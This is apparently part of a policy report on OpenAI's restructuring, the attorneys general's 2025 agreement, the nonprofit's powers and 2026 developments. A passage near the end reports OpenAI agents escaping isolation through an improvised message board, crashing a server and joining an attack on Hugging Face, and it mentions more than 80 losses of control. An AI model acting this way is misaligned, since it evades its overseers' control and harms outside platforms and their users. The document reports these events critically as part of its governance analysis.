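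The court did not decide that. Colins (2002), in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, upheld a preliminary injunction because the trial judge had reasonable grounds for granting it. The trial judge had only asked whether a premium was "a reasonable trade-off" for losing control permanently. He relied mostly on the likely harm to Hershey's employees and their town, and wanted a fuller inquiry. The inquiry never took place because the trustees called off the sale and he dismissed the injunction as moot, as Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reported.

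Stopping the sale may even have hurt the charity. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. They estimated the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million and concluded that the intervention had not helped the children. They also noted that the attorney general was running for governor at the time.

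But this finding does not carry over easily to OpenAI. The Hershey trust existed to run a school, which could use income from any investment. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to influence the technology its subsidiary develops. Money is therefore a much better substitute for control in Hershey's case than in OpenAI's, and the signatories' argument is probably stronger without the precedent.

### OpenAI's reasons for the plan

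In a court filing of 9 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its structure made it harder to attract investors and skilled staff, because every significant competitor could offer conventional equity. The signatories replied that the structure was supposed to put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They argued that OpenAI's purpose was not to gain market share, and that beating its competitors would serve the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI building AGI first.

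They doubted that it would be. They cited press reports that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing, rushed some tests to meet a release date, and failed to give a team working on the safety of future AI the 20% of its computing power it had promised. It had also supported regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. They argued that its nonprofit's duty to humanity set OpenAI apart from its competitors, and that the plan would remove that duty.

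But all of this had happened while the nonprofit was in control, which is awkward for people arguing that its control is essential. The signatories anticipated this objection in a footnote, writing that if OpenAI went beyond what its charitable commitment allowed, "the answer is to enforce it". One signatory, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, argued that a company that broke its promises under nonprofit oversight would behave even worse without it. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* instead argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever its formal structure.

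The footnote is right that the attorneys general can enforce a neglected duty but not one that no longer exists. However, the signatories cited no case of either official using this power against OpenAI. Keeping the duty would help only if the attorneys general, or a more determined board, were more willing to act in future.

OpenAI repeated its comparison with Anthropic and xAI, and added that those companies "do not support a nonprofit". Gandhi told Booth that the comparison was like asking why a conservation charity can't become a logging company when other logging companies exist. OpenAI also mentioned again that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. None of this letter's signatories did, as the group pointed out to Goldman (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

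The signatories argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard than other commercial companies and had repeatedly benefited from being a charity. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. This answers the comparison with Anthropic and xAI well, but it makes it harder to show that becoming a PBC would threaten OpenAI's mission. If some PBCs could develop AGI responsibly, the signatories had to explain why OpenAI's restructuring was a threat, and much of their evidence was OpenAI's record under the nonprofit.

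The signatories also expected OpenAI to argue that an American company must build AGI before a Chinese one does. OpenAI had not given this as a reason for the restructuring, but it had warned the White House's science office that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The signatories answered that OpenAI was not the only leading American developer, and that if an American lead was vital, a nonprofit could give its computing power, staff and technology to another company or to the government. They added that a profit-driven OpenAI might work against US security interests, as they believed the chipmaker Nvidia was doing when it lobbied for looser limits on exports to China.

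This was one of their weaker replies. OpenAI could transfer computers and technology, but it couldn't transfer its staff without their agreement, and in November 2023 nearly all of them had been ready to defy the board. The comparison with Nvidia was speculation about what OpenAI might do.

OpenAI wrote that it needed capital, and that investors wanted a simpler capital structure and were unfamiliar with capped profits. The signatories replied that this might explain removing the caps, but not removing nonprofit control. The board could already consider investors' interests when doing so advanced the mission, but it could not put those interests ahead of the mission. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor who signed the letter, doubted that the caps were a problem either, because a limit of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain" fundraising.

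There is some evidence on both sides of the question of whether nonprofit control deters investors. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* notes that nonprofits control Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex. However, none of these established businesses depends on outside investors as OpenAI did. OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion under its existing structure, but it stood to lose between $10 billion and $20 billion of its latest round, depending on the report, if it failed to restructure by the end of 2025. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, OpenAI conceded to Bonta in May 2025 that nonprofit oversight had itself deterred investors, which was the link the signatories had found missing.

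The Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, which makes this point harder for the signatories. They quoted that statement but also wrote that staying at the cutting edge advances the mission "at best indirectly". If investors would not fund a company under nonprofit control, the nonprofit might end up with complete control of a company that no longer mattered much, in which case the third premise would fail.

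Whether that was likely depended on how much money OpenAI would lose by keeping the nonprofit in control, which outsiders could not know. OpenAI had the figures and was asking for the change, so it seems fair that it should have had to produce them. In May 2025 it decided to leave the nonprofit in control, though it had not yet specified in what form, which suggests that ending that control was not essential.

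OpenAI's remaining reason for the plan was that it would make the nonprofit richer. The signatories pointed out that the nonprofit would only be exchanging an already valuable financial interest for shares. OpenAI had put no price on the control the nonprofit would also give up, so the nonprofit might receive nothing for that control. The signatories also saw no reason why the nonprofit had to give up control to make grants. They were right that OpenAI had not priced the control, but they gave it too little credit for offering the nonprofit shares that it could sell.

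### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI and to stop the restructuring in its planned form. They wanted to know which alternatives the board had considered, whether it had formally approved funding that depended on the restructuring, which directors had conflicts of interest, and who would own AGI. One well-chosen question was whether OpenAI believed that other leading AI companies were not aligned with its mission. OpenAI would have to explain a yes, but a no would make it hard to see why it had to beat those companies, and the stop-and-assist commitment might then apply to one of them.

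The "Not For Private Gain" letter asked that OpenAI's mission stay ahead of all other goals, including winning the race to AGI, and that the company's leaders keep a legal duty to that mission. It asked that directors and parties with a special interest in the matter, not only the attorneys general, be able to enforce that duty. It also asked that OpenAI keep its profit caps and its stop-and-assist commitment, and that AGI belong to the nonprofit or a similar body with no commercial owner.

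The signatories did not think stopping the plan would be enough, because the existing safeguards had not kept management from trying to remove them. The history of the Hershey trust offers some support for this view. Pennsylvania began requiring the attorney general to review any sale by the trust, but HistPhil (2025) describes decades of lawsuits and accusations of self-dealing afterwards.

The group therefore asked for a stronger board at OpenAI. A majority of directors would have no personal interest in the business, and the board would have the expertise to recognise decisions that went against the mission. It would also have its own staff and budget, prompt answers from management, and regular reports on anything that might conflict with the mission. The group asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring,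 and to oversee these changes themselves or appoint an independent body to do so.

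## The revised plan, the agreement with the attorneys general and its first year, May 2025 to December 2026

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the group published its letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC, and its investors would hold ordinary shares without profit caps. OpenAI said the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did now that there were many strong companies.

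The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also mentioned its consultations with civic leaders, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Investors were not alarmed. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* reports that SoftBank, which could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". Either investors had never much minded nonprofit control, or they expected the new version to be weak.

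### The group's second letter

Hedley and Whitmer suspected that the nonprofit's control would be weak. On 12 May they wrote to the attorneys general again with three others, including Calvin of Encode and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who had written a book on PBCs. OpenAI had not explained what it meant by "control", so Not For Private Gain (2025) examined what a controlling shareholder would get by default under Delaware law.

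A controlling shareholder can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court has called such control "often latent and indirect in form". Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the company, so its board could decide whether to release a model. As a controlling shareholder, the nonprofit could only replace the directors who had made a bad decision.

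The group argued that even this might not work, because directors chosen by the nonprofit would have the same balancing duty as directors chosen by investors. If the directors put profit first because they thought their duty required it, the nonprofit could dismiss them. But their successors would have the same duty in the same circumstances, and might have to make the same choice.

That goes a little too far, given the latitude courts allow PBC directors. The nonprofit could appoint people who wanted to put the mission first. The more serious problem was that nobody could make them do it. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board, so they would lose oversight of any decision this board no longer made.

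The group asked for two amendments. The first would have the PBC's certificate of incorporation state that directors and executives owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of shareholders. The second would give the nonprofit at least the powers it had held under the old operating agreement, including the power to dismiss executives. Failing that, the group asked OpenAI to set up another enforcement system as independent and robust as oversight by the attorneys general.

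### OpenAI's defence

On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta defending the new plan in response to the California coalition's petition of 9 April. They also settled a point that Hedley's group had raised. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. A sale of the company or a change to its mission would also need the nonprofit's consent.

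The lawyers argued that the petitioners were attacking a plan that no longer existed. They said the nonprofit was neither converting into a business nor giving up control, so there was no need to put a price on that control. They rejected a comparison with the nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s for the same reason. They also warned that rivals without a charitable mission were spending heavily, with Meta planning to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, they said, AGI might end up with a few such companies. Such competition is a good reason to raise money, but it doesn't explain why directors should have to weigh investors' returns against the mission.

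The lawyers also quoted the former employees' brief in OpenAI's favour. The employees had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard", and the lawyers used this to show that creating a for-profit company had served the mission. But the employees were referring to the nonprofit's control of that company. The lawyers promised that the nonprofit would control the PBC "just as" it controlled the existing business, then acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance three interests, a duty the existing business did not have.

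They also cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as a nonprofit that pursues its mission through a company it controls. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of that company, so the company's directors have no outside shareholders to consider. Whitmer was glad to learn that OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss directors, but called this "a far cry from the direct control" it still had.

### The October 2025 agreement

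The two attorneys general negotiated for another five months. Bonta's office signed its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a similar statement of no objection, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group counted 20 concessions. The six safeguards from its first letter fared as follows:

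| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the leaders' duty to the mission | Yes | No | Only against the nonprofit's directors, plus the terms of the agreement |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not stated | Yes, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
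| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not stated | Kept in the published Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |

The most important concession is a rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The second letter had asked for this priority in all decisions. The group regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

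The agreement does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. It also does not specify what the mission requires. A director could approve a risky release based on the Charter's statement that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, and a court would struggle to tell that reason from a commercial one.

The Safety and Security Committee existed before the restructuring, and the agreement keeps it under the nonprofit. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safety measures or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract must give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that details the committee's authority. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon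 computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings.

For everything else, the nonprofit depends on its power over the PBC's directors, whom only it can appoint. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares at the time. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against its wishes would take about 90% of the remaining shares, so on paper its position is quite secure.

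However, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so dismissing the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission would have meant dismissing themselves. The group pointed out that if these directors were mainly loyal to the PBC, their power to appoint its board would do little except protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' two sets of duties, and one more director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

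The PBC may not have to adopt the Charter, although the group wrote that it must and a lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions". California's text requires the PBC only to "publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission, so OpenAI could arguably comply by leaving the document on its website. The group acknowledged that the stop-and-assist commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate.

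The attorneys general gained some practical oversight. They can meet the nonprofit's directors twice a year and senior PBC executives every quarter. They also get 21 days' notice, but no veto, before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission, and they can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposal. California's agreement does not stop the nonprofit's board from giving up the special shares that carry its power of appointment, although Bonta could still argue in court that doing so breached the directors' duties.

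### The nonprofit's stake

The nonprofit received a stake worth much more than early reports had suggested. In January 2025 the Financial Times put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's last valuation of $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking. In October the nonprofit received 26%, worth about $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion.

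It also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would require growth of about 17% a year, and OpenAI would then be worth $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. OpenAI described the additional shares as "significant" but had not disclosed how many there would be.

Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. According to a 2023 press report, the nonprofit previously had a stake of about 2%, plus all profits above the caps. If profits stay below the caps, it now gets 26 cents of each dollar paid to shareholders, instead of perhaps about two cents. If profits pass every cap, it now gets 26 cents of each further dollar plus whatever the warrant adds, instead of the full dollar. So the nonprofit gave up much of its claim in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the caps.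 Outsiders can't calculate which arrangement is worth more without the details of the caps and the warrant.

The group also feared that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, including when the committee decided whether to release models. Any large shareholding creates some of this incentive, but an award that depends on reaching a particular value by a deadline strengthens it.

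In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22% but was worth roughly $190 billion. That month the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about half a per cent of the stake's estimated value. US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, but the rule does not cover OpenAI's nonprofit.

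### Reactions to the agreement

In November 2025 the group called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It found the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI especially sad, because the 2019 company had existed only to fund that goal.

Other critics were harsher. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit, and LAist reported that the coalition was angry about the agreement. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". An independent owner would have ended the overlap between the boards, which the attorneys general only slightly reduced.

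The attorneys general presented the agreement as a success. Jennings said she had aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of financial interests, preserve the nonprofit's control and secure fair treatment for the nonprofit. Her office had hired its own financial adviser to examine the deal. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California. The first condition in his agreement requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters there. Both officials promised to keep watching the company, and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

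### Five indicators and the record of 2026

The group named five indicators to watch over the following year: whether directors who sat on both boards managed their dual loyalties, whether the nonprofit appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise, whether it found an independent chief executive, whether the Safety and Security Committee had enough resources, and whether OpenAI disclosed more.

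The evidence on dual loyalties is mixed. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the committee had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that the nonprofit's powers work in practice, although OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description leaves out the role the attorneys general had negotiated for the nonprofit.

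Some directors also have business interests that could affect their judgement. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, and their companies are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment published after the agreement's first year, adds that OpenAI had a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. *OpenAI Report Card* appears to be by EyesOnOpenAI, because its publishers cite their own letter to Bonta of May 2026, and the coalition had written to urge him to revisit the agreement. A stake in a supplier does not prove that a director put it ahead of the mission, but it makes it more worrying that the PBC board has the power to judge its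 own directors' independence.

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. His expertise is close to what the group had asked for. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

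He was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that someone already on that board in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's board. Bonta does not appear to have objected. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

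By early September the nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive. It had made its first full-time hires in March, for grants and general operations. The group found no public evidence that any staff helped the committee oversee the PBC. The committee's members all serve part-time.

This mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an improvised message board since May. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but said they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible.

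The mission-only rule covers decisions about how to test and monitor unreleased models, so the group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with it. That seems fair, but the incident alone cannot prove a breach, because staff may have misjudged the danger without thinking of profit. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

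By early September, OpenAI had done little to meet the disclosure indicator. It had not published the warrant's terms, any plan for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment, or the document that sets out the committee's powers. The PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was still to come.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), and its finance chief expects the company to be public in 2027 or sooner. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive the listing. A listing could help the company's critics, because the shareholding needed to sue the PBC's directors would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million.

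### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also says that OpenAI was obstructing his investigation and had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The introduction quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that matches a sentence in Christiano's statement word for word.

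Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack.

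Bonta brought the suit under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He did not cite charity law in the complaint's heading or mention the October 2025 agreement in its introduction. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so charity law could still come into the case. But Bonta could have brought much the same claims against a company that had never been a nonprofit.

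He may have chosen these laws because they are easier to apply to the attack. To enforce the mission-only rule, he would probably have to show what the directors considered in making a decision, or that they failed to make one they should have. For a nuisance claim, he can focus on what OpenAI did and the danger it created. But he also alleges that OpenAI has repeatedly put "growth and rapid development over safety and accountability". If he can prove that the directors themselves made that choice, he will have much of the evidence he would need to enforce the agreement.
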